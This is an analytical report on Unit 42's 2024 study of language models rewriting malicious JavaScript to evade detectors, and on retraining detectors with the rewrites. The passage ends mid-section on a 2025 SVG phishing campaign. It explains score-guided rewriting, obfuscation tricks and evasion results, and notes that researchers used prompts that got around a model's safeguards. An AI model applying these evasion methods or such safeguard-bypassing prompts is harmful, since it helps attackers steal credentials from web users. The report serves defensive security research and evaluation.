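# The 2024 Unit 42 study of malicious JavaScript rewritten by language models

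## How malicious JavaScript is detected and disguised

Unit 42 is the threat research and security consulting team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products. In December 2024 it published *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, a study of malicious JavaScript, which is code in a web page or attachment that harms whoever opens it, for example by stealing a password. The study describes two experiments. In one, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code that can write and rewrite both) rewrote existing malicious scripts, and the company's own detector changed its verdict from malicious to benign for 88% of the scripts tested. In the other, the team retrained the detector on rewritten scripts, and its detection rate on later real-world samples rose by 10%. Both results depend on how a detector reaches a verdict and on the tricks attackers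 were already using against it.

### Why attackers use JavaScript

JavaScript is the programming language of web pages, and practically every browser runs it as soon as a page loads, without asking for the visitor's permission. According to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of client-side programming languages for websites* (2026), 98.9% of all websites used it in September 2026. A security product therefore cannot block all JavaScript, and malicious scripts appear among many harmless ones.

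JavaScript suits both phishing and delivering malware. Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets, often through a fake login page. SocGholish, a JavaScript program that poses as a browser update and then downloads other malicious software, made up 30% of the detections in the Center for Internet Security's *Top 10 Malware Q4 2025* (2026), which draws on monitoring for US state and local governments.

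Unit 42 also chose JavaScript because the same function can be written in a great many ways, which is the most important reason for this study. A programmer can give a variable any name, write a web address as one string or as several joined together, and swap one kind of loop for another. Compiled programs leave much less room for such changes. Etter, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evading Deep Learning-Based Malware Detectors via Obfuscation* that changing a single byte can corrupt a Windows executable. A careless edit will also break a script, but scripts allow far more harmless edits.

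### From a phishing page to a verdict

In a hypothetical attack, an office worker follows a link in an email about an unpaid invoice. The page shows a blurred document and a button marked "View invoice". When she clicks the button, a script draws a copy of her employer's webmail login over the document. The script sends whatever she types to the attacker's server, then displays a "wrong password" message so that she thinks she mistyped it.

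Many traditional phishing filters search a page's HTML, the markup that describes its contents, for a login form or a company logo. This page has no form in its HTML until the user clicks, a trick called client-side cloaking. *PhishingJS*, Unit 42's 2021 account of a detector of the same name, gives this trick as the reason the detector was built to examine scripts instead.

PhishingJS uses static analysis, which judges code from its text without running it. ZOZZLE, an earlier static detector, applied statistical models to a script's grammatical structure, according to the overview in *Enhancing JavaScript Malware Detection through Weighted Behavioral DFAs* (2025). For PhishingJS, Unit 42 trained a neural network on about 120,000 phishing scripts and 300,000 benign ones. The network learned the patterns that separated the two sets during training, so no expert had to list warning signs in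 advance.

The network scores each script on a page separately, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more malicious. Suppose that on the invented page the menu script scores 0.02 and the script that draws the login form scores 0.97. The company then compares each score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the login script counts as malicious and the firewall blocks the page, but at 0.99 the script gets through. A low threshold stops more phishing but also blocks more legitimate login pages, which customers will not tolerate for long. An attacker can therefore get a script through by lowering its score below the threshold, without making it look completely innocent.

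Attackers can hide code from static analysis by encrypting it. If a script stores its form-drawing code as an encrypted string and decrypts it in the visitor's browser, the script's text contains little more than gibberish and a decryption routine. *ScriptNet* (2019), a paper on another neural detector, notes that malicious scripts often unpack their real content only when they run. Static analysis can still detect such scripts. ScriptNet achieved high accuracy on obfuscated scripts from text alone, and PhishingJS gave a score of 1.00000 to a fake SharePoint login page that consisted of one scrambled string and the code to unscramble it. A neural network can learn to treat scrambling as evidence of malice, but it has less evidence to use when malicious code reads like ordinary code.

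Behavioral analysis, usually called dynamic analysis in the research literature, judges code by what it does when run or simulated. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of methods for spotting malicious web addresses, describes it as running the code in a controlled sandbox and observing the result. A sandbox that opens the invented page and clicks the button will record a login form appearing and a password being sent to an unrelated server. Renaming variables doesn't change this behavior, and neither does encrypting the code, because the browser has to decrypt it before running it.

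An automated visitor that loads the page but does not click will record only a blurred picture and a button. Unit 42 reports that many phishing detection systems cannot handle such interactions. A script can also wait for some other condition that never occurs in a sandbox. *FV8* (2024) presents one remedy, a modified JavaScript engine that forces a script to run branches it would otherwise skip. The behavior tool that Unit 42 used in its own study similarly simulates several possible paths through a script. Even a complete list of a script's actions needs interpreting, because a genuine webmail page also displays a form and sends a password to a server. Combining the two kinds of analysis helps, but the 2025 overview that describes ZOZZLE lists scalability among the problems of the combined systems.

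Security vendors combine these methods differently, so their verdicts on the same file often disagree. VirusTotal, a public service, scans a submitted file with many vendors' products and shows which ones flag it as malicious. Researchers use the number of detections as a rough measure of how well known a piece of malware is. A file with no detections may be harmless, or the vendors may not recognize it yet.

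### Obfuscation and its fingerprints

Attackers were disguising scripts long before language models existed. Obfuscation changes how code looks, but not what it does, to make it harder to read or recognize. Simple techniques include splitting or encoding strings, renaming variables and inserting dead code, which has no effect on the result. A more elaborate technique, control flow flattening, breaks up a script's structure so that it is hard to follow from top to bottom. Few people do any of this by hand. Unit 42 singles out obfuscator.io, a tool that applies such techniques automatically. Its package version had more than 180,000 downloads a week at the time of the study, presumably mostly by developers protecting their own code from copying.

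Automation also weakens the disguise, because the tool makes its changes in predefined ways and its outputs resemble one another. *CASCADE* (2025), a paper on a Google system for undoing obfuscation, attributes much of this resemblance to helper functions that obfuscation tools build from templates and that a human analyst recognizes easily. These functions can reveal which tool was used even when an attacker's script hides the password theft very well.

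Detecting that code is disguised does not show whether it is malicious. Etter and colleagues report that criminals compress Windows malware with a tool called UPX so often that most detectors treat UPX compression as malicious without examining the file inside, which causes false alarms. Detecting the disguise can also be unreliable. *CASCADE* describes a case in which one slightly altered helper function defeated Webcrack, an existing program that undoes obfuscation by matching patterns. People cope with such variation better than fixed rules do.

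Unit 42's own reporting casts doubt on the claim that standard obfuscation tools are easy to catch. *The Unit 42 Threat Frontier*, its 2024 report on AI risks, briefly describes the same JavaScript research and says that samples made by a language model were "just as good as obfuscation tools" at evading a popular multi-vendor antivirus scanner. That would be a poor result if vendors reliably caught the tools' output. Most likely, defenders can find the tools' fingerprints if they look for them, but many commercial products did not check for them.

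The language model was clearly better than obfuscator.io at producing code that looks natural. Unit 42 measured this with entropy, a standard gauge of randomness in text. Entropy is usually calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the text and the sum covers every character used. A file of one repeated letter has an entropy of 0, while a file that uses 64 characters equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character. Ordinary code falls in between because some letters and words recur often, and encoded strings and machine-made names tend to raise its entropy. Unit 42 disguised a random selection of scripts both with a language model and with similar techniques from obfuscator.io. The entropy of the language model's versions stayed much closer to that of the originals. This is decent evidence that the rewrites lack one conspicuous mark of machine obfuscation, but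 it doesn't show whether a detector would pass them, since a detector may use many other features of the text.

### Adversarial machine learning

Disguising code to evade a particular detector is a form of adversarial machine learning, the search for inputs that a trained model misclassifies. With malware, the searcher keeps the code's function the same and changes its form until its malicious score drops below the detector's threshold. After each change, the searcher must check whether the detector still flags the code and whether the code still works.

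Researchers were automating the disguise of malware well before they used chatbots to do it. Etter and colleagues tabulate ten studies, published between 2018 and 2022, that searched for disguises using methods such as genetic algorithms, random changes and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which actions work. The table lists the method of one 2021 study as "deep language modeling". Seven of the ten studies only added material, typically by appending harmless bytes to a program, because altering the program itself risked breaking it. Etter and colleagues had a reinforcement learning system disguise whole files with an open-source encryption tool, and it evaded detection more often than earlier systems of its type.

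They also assumed an attacker who learns only whether the detector caught the file. This makes evasion harder than it would be if the attacker could see the detector's score. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 would show that the last change helped, but it leaves the verdict unchanged, so an attacker who sees only verdicts learns nothing from it.

Most academic work of this kind is defensive. Disguised samples that get past a detector are added to its training data, and the next version should catch more of them. Unit 42's study took both the attack and the retraining from this earlier work, but used a language model to disguise the code. A language model can rename, restructure and reimplement code on a plain instruction, and the result reads as though a programmer had written it.

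### Criminal chatbots and the turn to rewriting

The public worry at the time was instead that language models would write new malware for anybody who asked. In June 2023 a private chatbot called WormGPT went on sale on criminal forums, advertised with posters and sample answers. Trustwave's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* dates the first advertisements for FraudGPT, promoted as an unrestricted alternative, to 22 July at the latest. Trustwave could not confirm that the sample answers in the WormGPT advertisements were genuine.

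Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* examined discussions on four criminal forums and found users calling both WormGPT and FraudGPT scams. WormGPT closed in August 2023, and its developer conceded in the farewell post that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Trend Micro's *Back to the Hype* listed FraudGPT among the offers that came without a demonstration or any evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), Trend Micro considered WormGPT the only real criminal language model it had found. Unit 42 judged the claims about such models "largely unsubstantiated in almost all cases", citing users' complaints about broken formatting and a poor grasp of code.

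Forum gossip about shoddy products is weak evidence of what better models could do, and Sophos warned that its four forums were not representative of criminals in general. In its own tests in 2024, Unit 42 asked a model for code that would carry out common attack techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog. Many of the results did not work. Those that did could perform only one task each and broke easily, and the team had to use prompts that got around the model's safeguards to get even these. The model did better when the team supplied published descriptions of existing malware. Given an article about BumbleBee, a fairly basic tool for controlling a hacked web server, it produced an imitation with similar functions and a similar look. It could not do the same for more complex malware.

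The team concluded from this that language models were not yet proficient at writing new malware. That judgment is now out of date. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the newest models "extraordinarily capable" at finding vulnerabilities and generating exploits, and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says AI now builds deployment-ready malware.

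Language models wrote poor malware from scratch but did tolerably well with an existing example, so in 2024 the Unit 42 team gave them a finished script and asked for another version of it. Unit 42 found this "much more feasible", and the trade site The Hacker News led its December report on the study, *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024), with that finding. The model no longer needed to produce a method for stealing passwords, because the original script already had one. The team could also check each new version against the original, and a rewrite had failed if it behaved differently.

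## The rewriting experiment and its 88% result

Unit 42 automated both the rewriting and the checking. In each round a language model proposed several changed versions of a script. A simulation tool listed what each version would do when run, such as inserting content into the page, redirecting the visitor or contacting a server, and the system discarded any version whose list differed from the original's. The company's detector scored the remaining versions, and the one with the lowest malicious score went on to the next round. The changes involved layout, names, text strings, unused code and new implementations of existing functions.

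The team ran this process on "a few hundred" different malicious scripts, and the detector's verdict changed from malicious to benign for 88% of them.

Unit 42 did not explain how it picked the scripts, and this matters more than the vague sample size. If the scripts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points with 200 scripts and about 3 with 500. But phishing scripts often come in families of near-copies, and if one family dominated the set, the 88% result would mostly describe that family.

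Unit 42 also did not name the language model or report what share of the model's versions the simulation tool discarded. The discards don't affect the 88%, but they affect how much the method costs. If nine in ten versions broke the script, an attacker would pay for ten to get one that worked. The 88% is not an upper limit, even for this detector. The search was greedy, meaning it always took the best immediate step and never went back, so it could miss a change that only helped two rounds later. A better model might also have proposed better changes.

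The 88% figure applies only to a static detector. The experiment kept only variants with the same list of behaviors as the original, so behavioral analysis would have had as much evidence against them as before.

Press reports soon attached the 88% to the wrong scripts. The figure applies only to one company's detector and a few hundred scripts. The original headline in The Hacker News, preserved in Cyware's *AI Could Generate 10,000 Malware Variants, Evading Detection in 88% of Case* (2024), merges two experiments. The 10,000 variants were training material for a better detector, and Unit 42 gave no evasion rate for them. The Hacker News article itself ties the 88% to the company's own detector, but still presents the 10,000 variants as a product of the evasion work. Raywood's *LLM Could Generate Thousands of Malware Variants* repeats the headline's mistake in its text and extends the claim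 to "deep learning models" in general.

### One phishing script in three rounds

Unit 42 published one example in full, a real script from a phishing page that stole login details. The detector scored the original, which closely resembled scripts in its training data, as almost certainly malicious. After three rounds of rewriting, it scored the script as almost certainly benign. The table also shows the odds for each score, calculated by treating the score as a probability and dividing it by one minus the score.

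| Version of the script | Malicious score | Implied odds that it is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99999976 | about 4.2 million to 1 |
| After a change of layout | 0.99843687 | about 640 to 1 |
| After a change to text strings | about 0.91 | about 10 to 1 |
| After a change of names | 0.007577492 | about 1 to 130 |

The first drop, which Unit 42 calls "very slight", is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but was the largest of the three in terms of odds. The change of layout cut the odds by a factor of about 6,500, compared with roughly 60 for the second change and 1,300 for the third. Neural networks of this type usually work on a scale much like the logarithm of the odds and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 only at the end, so the odds are probably the better guide to what happened inside the detector. If so, most of the detector's extreme confidence in this script depended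 on how the code was laid out, which doesn't affect whether it steals passwords.

The example also shows why access to the score helped. At a threshold of 0.9, the verdict changed only in the third round. An attacker who saw only verdicts would have seen "malicious" after both the first and second rounds, with no sign that the odds had fallen by a factor of 400,000 in between. Unit 42's system checked the score of every surviving version in every round and used it to guide the rewriting. Outsiders usually cannot do that with a commercial product. They can still make many changes without seeing the score and test whether the result gets through, as users of ordinary obfuscation tools do, but there is no reason to expect an 88% result from that.

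One of the changes in the post's example split a web address in two, but the printed halves do not join into the original address, because a slash has moved from the end to just before the domain name. This may be a typing error, and browsers ignore an extra slash there anyway. But Unit 42 checked that the variants behaved the same using its own simulation tool, which has to treat some differences as harmless and others as disqualifying, and it did not report trying them in an ordinary browser.

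### From thirteen vendors to none

The team then uploaded the rewritten script to VirusTotal. Thirteen vendors had flagged the original, but no vendor flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. Unit 42 concluded that the attack works against other companies' products as well as its own detector.

This claim matters because, if evasion transfers between detectors, an attacker would not need to see the score of the product that protects a victim. The attacker could use another detector's scores to guide the rewriting and hope that the result also evades the victim's product. There is a decent theoretical reason to expect some transfer, since detectors trained on similar malware tend to learn similar features, so a change that misleads one will often mislead another.

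The published evidence is thin. The drop from 13 detections to zero comes from a single script, which the team chose as its illustration. For the other scripts, Unit 42 mentions "significant reductions" in the number of vendors that detected them but gives no figures. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service uses over 70 scanners and blocklists, so with only 13 detections, most vendors had probably missed the original script too.

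A vendor whose engine missed the script on VirusTotal might still have stopped it in a victim's browser. A 2017 Virus Bulletin paper on myths about VirusTotal quotes the service's warning that its engines are command-line versions and that the desktop products may add behavioral analysis. However, VirusTotal also notes that vendors very often configure their engines specially for the service, for example with stronger heuristics, the rules of thumb that flag code as suspicious. A script that gets past an engine with stronger heuristics will probably also get past the static part of the vendor's commercial product.

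The four days are hard to interpret. Virus Bulletin describes a malicious file that only 3 of 39 scanners on another service detected on 5 June 2017. By 9 June, 34 of 61 products on VirusTotal detected it, so four days can be enough time for vendors to catch up. But that file was linked to an exploit, code that attacks a software flaw, and a few scanners already recognized it. Unit 42's variant was not being used to attack anyone. VirusTotal shares scan results with vendors, who use them to improve their products, but vendors have little reason to examine a file that no scanner flags, so they probably never examined this one.

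*SecRL-Prune* (2026), a paper on shrinking language models that write code, offers some independent support for Unit 42's example. It includes a small test in which two shrunken models rewrote malware, apparently without a detector's score to guide them. Detections of the one JavaScript sample fell from 9 of 62 engines to 1 of 62 with either model. Two Python samples started at 28 and 25 of 63 engines and ended between 6 and 12. Three samples tested at one point in time cannot establish a rate, but they make it less likely that Unit 42's thirteen-to-none result was a fluke. They also suggest that a rewrite can evade many scanners without any access to a score.

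### Did it take a language model?

Ordinary tools can also hide malicious scripts from many scanners. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*, Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023) submitted 1,462 malicious scripts to VirusTotal and tracked eight engines that were good at detecting them. On average, the engines missed 0.8% of the original scripts. After the researchers ran the scripts through standard obfuscation and minification tools, without using a language model or search, the engines missed between 34% and 51%, depending on the technique. Minification, which only makes a script more compact, had the smallest effect, at 34%.

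Unit 42's post gives no baseline figure for how often obfuscator.io's output evaded the company's detector, so nobody can tell how much of the 88% is due to the language model and how much to a search that kept the best of several versions in every round. A fair comparison would run the same search with an ordinary tool making the changes. In the published example, all three successful changes were kinds that ordinary tools also make. The last one replaced a descriptive variable name with the single letter "a", as a minifier would, which made the code look less natural.

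The argument for the language model therefore rests on the entropy comparison, in which its variants stayed closer to the originals than obfuscator.io's did. But entropy depends only on each character's share of the text and ignores order. The strings "abab" and "aabb" both have an entropy of 1 bit per character, and shuffling all the characters of a working script into nonsense would not change its entropy. Unit 42 did not publish the detector's verdicts on the scripts in this comparison, so the comparison cannot show which kind of disguise evades detection more often.

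There is still some reason to think that looking natural helps a malicious script evade detection. Ren and colleagues trained four research detectors on data in which all the malicious scripts were obfuscated and none of the benign ones were. The detectors then caught all the obfuscated malware but only between 14% and 83% of the malware in plain form, because they had learned to recognize obfuscation instead of malice. In another test, one of the four detectors, trained on scripts without added obfuscation, missed just 2% of obfuscated malware on average but also flagged 80% of obfuscated harmless scripts. Against a detector like that, an off-the-shelf obfuscation tool would probably make an attacker's script easier to catch, whereas a rewrite that resembles ordinary code might get through. It is unclear how many commercial detectors behave this way, but the high miss rates on VirusTotal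 suggest that the eight engines there mostly did not.

### Academic tests of model-written variants

*LLMalMorph* (2025) reports some of the failure counts missing from Unit 42's post, but for Windows programs instead of scripts. The researchers had an openly available language model rewrite parts of ten known malicious programs, including ransomware and information stealers, and obtained 618 variants. On VirusTotal, 449 of them (73%) had a lower detection rate than the original program.

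Most of the reductions were modest. For the simplest program, the average share of engines that flagged it fell from 72% to 41%. For three programs that were more complex, the share fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, and for Conti, a well-known ransomware program, it fell from 65% to 64%. None of these drops came close to a fall from thirteen vendors to none, but the originals were much better known, and 59% to 83% of engines detected them at the outset.

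Variants with lower detection rates also didn't always work as the original malware did. The researchers recorded the requests that each program made to Windows while running, and counted a variant as intact if it reproduced at least 96% of the original's sequence in the same order. Among the variants with lower detection on VirusTotal, the intact share ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for RedPetya, another ransomware program. Four in five of these Conti variants had therefore probably lost some of their function. Unit 42 used its simulation tool to filter out this kind of damage. It did not report the share of versions it discarded, but the *LLMalMorph* results give a rough idea of how large that share could have been. It was perhaps lower, because scripts are easier to rewrite than Windows programs. The *LLMalMorph* researchers also spent 13.67 hours debugging their variants by hand, a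 little over a minute each, before they all compiled.

*LLMalMorph* reports a success rate of "up to 91%" against a detector based on machine learning. That looks similar to the 88%, but it is the best result among 24 combinations of program and type of change. In 15 of the 24, no variant got past the detector. The detector had recognized only four of the ten original programs, and two other detectors that the researchers tried had recognized none, so evasion could not be tested against those two.

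Unit 42's success was so much more consistent probably in large part because it tuned every variant against a detector, which the other study's researchers did not do. The two studies also used different programming languages, language models and detectors, so the size of that effect is a guess.

Both studies looked at variants one at a time, so they don't show whether a vendor that has caught one variant can recognize the next. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a data-stealing program from scratch, half from a plain description of the task and half from instructions to depart from earlier versions. The code varied widely, and each working version cost 41 to 73 cents. Yet for each of the program's four parts, one to three signatures (fixed text patterns that a scanner can search for) were enough to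 catch every version in either half.

This helps defenders only to a limited extent. The patterns came from the connections between the parts of the program, which the experiment's design had fixed in advance. Hortea and colleagues warn that a program generated in one piece would have no such connections, and many phishing scripts are small enough to write that way.

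## Retraining the detector on rewritten scripts

A vendor can train its detector on rewritten scripts if fixed patterns don't reliably catch them. Unit 42 collected real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, used a language model to turn them into 10,000 distinct variants, and added these to the detector's training set. The team then tested the retrained detector on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later, and the detection rate rose by 10%.

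Adding altered copies of existing examples to a training set is a standard technique called data augmentation. People who train image classifiers often add mirrored photographs so that the network learns to recognize a cat facing either way. Training on rewritten scripts should similarly help a detector recognize malicious code that has been altered but behaves the same. No expert has to label the rewritten scripts, because a variant that behaves like a known phishing script is also a phishing script.

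### Training on old scripts, testing on new ones

A security company trains its detector on scripts it has already collected, then uses it on scripts that attackers write later. Splitting a collection at random into training and test scripts doesn't reproduce this, because it puts near-copies from the same phishing family on both sides. A detector can then score well just by recognizing scripts that closely match its training data.

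The resulting error can be large. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested Drebin, a well-known detector of malicious Android apps, on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Drebin scored 0.85 when the years were mixed at random, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. Unit 42's split by date avoids most of this error, so its 10% gain is better evidence about future attacks than a larger gain on a random split would be.

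Detectors also get worse as malware changes. In *AsmRAG* (2026), one established detector's F1 score fell from 0.948 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no product flags them. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector regularly on new samples labeled by experts. Unit 42 did not compare retraining on its variants with this remedy. Its test started from scripts from 2021, so it doesn't show how much the variants would add to last month's real samples for a company that receives new phishing scripts every day.

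The language model itself could also leak information across the split by date. Such models learn from public internet data up to some cutoff date, so one trained on code published in 2022 or 2023 could bring later habits into its rewrite of a 2021 script and expose the detector to patterns from the test period. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists data leakage as a flaw in 57% of the papers it examined on language models in security. The effect is probably small here, because instructions such as renaming variables or splitting strings give the model little opportunity to introduce later habits.

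### What the 10% could mean

Unit 42 published neither the old detection rate nor the new one, so the 10% rise could mean a tenth more than before or ten percentage points more. If the old detector caught 70% of the later scripts, the retrained one would catch 77% under the first reading and 80% under the second. Out of 1,000 malicious scripts, the number missed would fall from 300 to either 230 or 200. Since no detector can catch more than 100%, the old one caught at most about 91% of the later scripts and missed at least about 9%.

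Unit 42 suggests, as "one possible explanation", that retraining made the detector depend less on surface features. This fits the published example, in which changing only the layout cut the implied odds that the script was malicious by a factor of thousands. The team could have tested this by making the same surface changes to a set of scripts and comparing how far the old and new detectors' scores moved, but it reported no such test.

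The retrained detector might also flag more scripts overall, including harmless ones. Kan and colleagues found that when they raised the share of malware in the training data, their Android detectors caught more malware, but a smaller share of the alarms was correct. Adding 10,000 malicious scripts also raises the share of malware, though perhaps only slightly, from 29% to 30% if the training set was about the size of the one for PhishingJS. Unit 42 did not report the rate of false alarms, which would help show whether the detector flagged more harmless scripts. This is the most serious gap in the experiment, because lowering a detector's threshold is enough to raise its detection rate.

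The study also lacks a comparison with variants from ordinary tools. Obfuscator.io could easily have produced 10,000 variants, and if training on those had improved the detector as much, the defense would not need a language model. Research on Android malware suggests this is possible. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) retrained seven detectors on malware that they had disguised with pieces of code from harmless apps. A measure of average performance over the following three years rose from 26.7 to 29.5 out of 100, but the average F1 score in the first month fell from 80.4 to 74.8.

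Training on variants written by a language model doesn't always improve a detector. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) describes a detector of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in somebody else's web page. Its F1 score was 0.9981 without the model's examples and 0.9978 with them. This is only weak evidence against Unit 42's result, because the detector was already nearly perfect and the new examples made up a very small part of its training data.

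### When the attacker tries again

Unit 42 did not report running its rewriting attack against the retrained detector, so outsiders don't know how far, if at all, the attack's 88% success rate would have fallen. Detecting later scripts that criminals wrote for their own purposes is a different task from resisting an attacker who tunes each script against the new detector.

An older experiment shows how badly the second task can go. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) describes MalGAN, a system that disguises Windows malware. MalGAN represents each program by which of 160 system functions it calls. One neural network, the generator, proposes extra function calls to add to a malicious program. A second network is trained to imitate the detector under attack, and the generator uses its output to learn which additions evade detection.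 One detector caught 95% of the malware in the test set before MalGAN disguised it and 0.2% afterward.

Hu and Tan then retrained the detector on the disguised examples, and it caught all of them. But when they retrained the generator against the new detector, detection fell back to zero after a single pass through the training data. They repeated both steps ten times and got the same result.

Unit 42's detector would probably not have collapsed so completely. MalGAN changed only lists of function calls and didn't have to produce a working program. Hu and Tan also assumed that attackers could get a copy of each updated detector. According to *Stopping AI-Powered Threats*, a later product announcement from Palo Alto Networks, the company's detection requires analysis in the cloud, so an outsider would have to learn from which pages it blocks.

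Retraining can also work much better than it did in 2017 if the attacker uses only the kinds of changes that the detector was trained on. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, McFadden and colleagues reduced the success rate of a fresh attack to about 10%. It rose to 91% when the attacker could also use kinds of changes that were not in the detectors' training. An attacker who gives a language model a new kind of rewriting instruction might have the same advantage against Unit 42's detector.

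*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) retrains a neural detector without writing malware variants. The detector converts each program into a list of numbers, and its last layer uses that list to classify the program as malicious or harmless. *Phantomware* generates these lists directly, so there is no program to test and none that could escape and do harm. It shifts the list g of a harmless program to g + αΔ, where Δ is the direction that separates a given malware family from harmless software and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Rullo labels the new lists malicious and retrains only the last layer.

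For each of 57 families of Windows malware, Rullo trained a detector on five samples from that family and many from the other families, then tested it on the family's ten newest samples. The detectors caught 510 of the 570 test samples. Adding 50 synthetic examples per family raised the total to 558, a gain of 8 percentage points, or 9% in relative terms. Unit 42's 10% gain is close to this whether it means percentage points or a relative increase.

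Rullo also reports that retraining raised false alarms from under 1% of harmless programs to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Retraining on disguised malware from 11 existing attack techniques raised them by a similar amount, so Phantomware is not unusual in this respect. For a web filter, which checks a great many harmless pages, even a 1% rate would be far too high. These figures show why a higher detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, though they don't prove that Unit 42's detector had the same problem.

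Using 500 synthetic examples per family instead of 50 brought no further benefit, and Rullo concludes that variety matters more than quantity. If Unit 42 made its 10,000 variants from only a few hundred original scripts, many of the variants may therefore have added nothing new to the training data. Unit 42 did not say how many scripts it started from.

The retrained Windows detectors caught 1,886 of 1,961 disguised programs, or 96%, but the disguises had been tuned against the old detector. This test matches the first half of Hu and Tan's exchange, in which their retrained detector also did very well, but Rullo did not run the second half.

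### Deployment and three phishing pages

By December 2024 the company was using a retrained detector in Advanced URL Filtering, its service for blocking harmful web pages. Unit 42 says in its summary that it trained this detector on "tens of thousands" of rewritten scripts. It may therefore not be the version from the experiment with 10,000, and the 10% figure may not apply to it exactly.

The figures for what the detector catches in the field also differ. The summary reports thousands of new phishing and malware pages a week, while the conclusion reports tens of thousands of JavaScript-based attacks a week. Both could be true if the same page is used to attack several people or if many of the attacks come from known pages. Neither figure shows what retraining contributed, because Unit 42 did not say how many of these pages the old detector would have caught.

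As examples, the team described three phishing pages that the detector found in November 2024:

- A fake webmail login sent stolen passwords to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram. Its script resembled one that first appeared in May 2022, but the older script had no Telegram function.
- A Korean-language webmail page sent passwords to a legitimate service for hosting online forms. It told the victim that it was checking the login, then reported a failure.
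- A third page changed its background to suit the victim's email domain and disabled right-clicking, which makes a page slightly harder to inspect.

Nobody had yet submitted any of the three scripts to VirusTotal in that exact form. A trivial edit is enough for a file to count as new, so their absence doesn't show that other vendors' products would have missed them.

The script on the Telegram page sends out passwords in a new way, which would have disqualified it as a variant in Unit 42's own experiment. The detector may have recognized the page because it resembles the 2022 script. If so, the detector handled a change in function as well as appearance. That explanation is only a guess, since the team did not report how the old detector scored the page.

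Unit 42 did not claim that a language model had written any of these scripts. It described them as similar to existing phishing scripts, with obfuscation, renamed variables and small differences in function, all of which criminals could already produce before 2022. Yet in its later announcement, Palo Alto Networks presents the Telegram page as an example of an attack generated by a language model, without offering evidence such as comments typical of a chatbot or a record of the attacker's tools. The detector's score isn't evidence of this either, because it rates how malicious a script is, not who or what wrote it.

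The announcement also describes the script as looking "organic and benign", although Unit 42 had to undo its obfuscation before showing readable code. An ordinary obfuscation tool is at least as likely as a language model to have altered the script. The page is evidence that the detector catches altered phishing scripts, but it should not be taken as evidence that criminals are using language models to rewrite them.

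### Undoing the disguise first

A defender can try to remove a script's disguise before judging the code, instead of teaching a detector to recognize many disguises. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents JSIMPLIFIER, a tool that does this in three stages. It first repairs broken syntax and puts the code into a standard form. It then simplifies what it can from the text alone, and runs small pieces in an isolated environment when it can't work out their result otherwise. Finally, a language model gives the variables and functions meaningful names.

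This could have undone much of the disguise in Unit 42's published example. Standard formatting would remove the layout changes, and such a tool routinely joins the pieces of a split web address. The original variable names can't be recovered, but a detector trained on code that had gone through the same renaming might not need them. A function reimplemented by a language model is harder to deal with, because both versions are ordinary code and there may be nothing to undo.

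Zhou and colleagues tested their tool on 20 kinds of obfuscation, including one modeled on the Unit 42 study, and it handled all of them. But they used only one short piece of code for each kind, and three older tools also passed the test based on Unit 42's work, so that test was not very demanding.

JSIMPLIFIER reduced a standard measure of code length by 88.2% on a benchmark of 1,296 scripts with combined obfuscation techniques, but by only 5.66% on 1,000 real malicious scripts. Its output was always valid JavaScript, but only 83 of the 100 scripts that the team checked still behaved as before. The failures came mainly from the language model's renaming, which sometimes left the code referring to variables that no longer existed.

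A broken script is less of a problem for a static detector, which never runs it, than for an analyst who wants to see what it does. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because the full process took an average of 87 seconds per script, far too long for a filter that has to classify scripts while a page loads. Leaving out the renaming cut this to about 9 seconds. Zhou and colleagues designed JSIMPLIFIER mainly to help people read malicious code, and in a small trial with nine participants it helped novices more than experts. They did not test whether a detector catches more malicious scripts after the tool has cleaned them up.

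## What attackers did with language models in 2025 and 2026

Unit 42 warned in 2024 that criminals could use language models to disguise malware they already had. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 include attempts, in which somebody built a tool but never used it on a victim, and deployed attacks, in which the disguised code reached real targets. Deployed attacks support the warning more strongly than attempts do, but the disguise may have made no difference. Evasion succeeded only if the code got past a defense that would have stopped the undisguised version, and none of these cases clearly shows that.

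### A phishing script made of business words

The closest match to the warning is a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to write mainly to organizations in the United States. Each email looked like a notice about a shared file. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain JavaScript. Opening it led to a page with a CAPTCHA, and a fake login page would very likely have followed.

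The file began with code for a business dashboard, including chart bars and month labels, all invisible to the victim. The malicious code was hidden as a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares", which the script decoded when it ran. Phishing scripts more often hide their code with encryption. A string of English words looks less random than encrypted text, so this disguise probably had lower entropy than most machine-made obfuscation.

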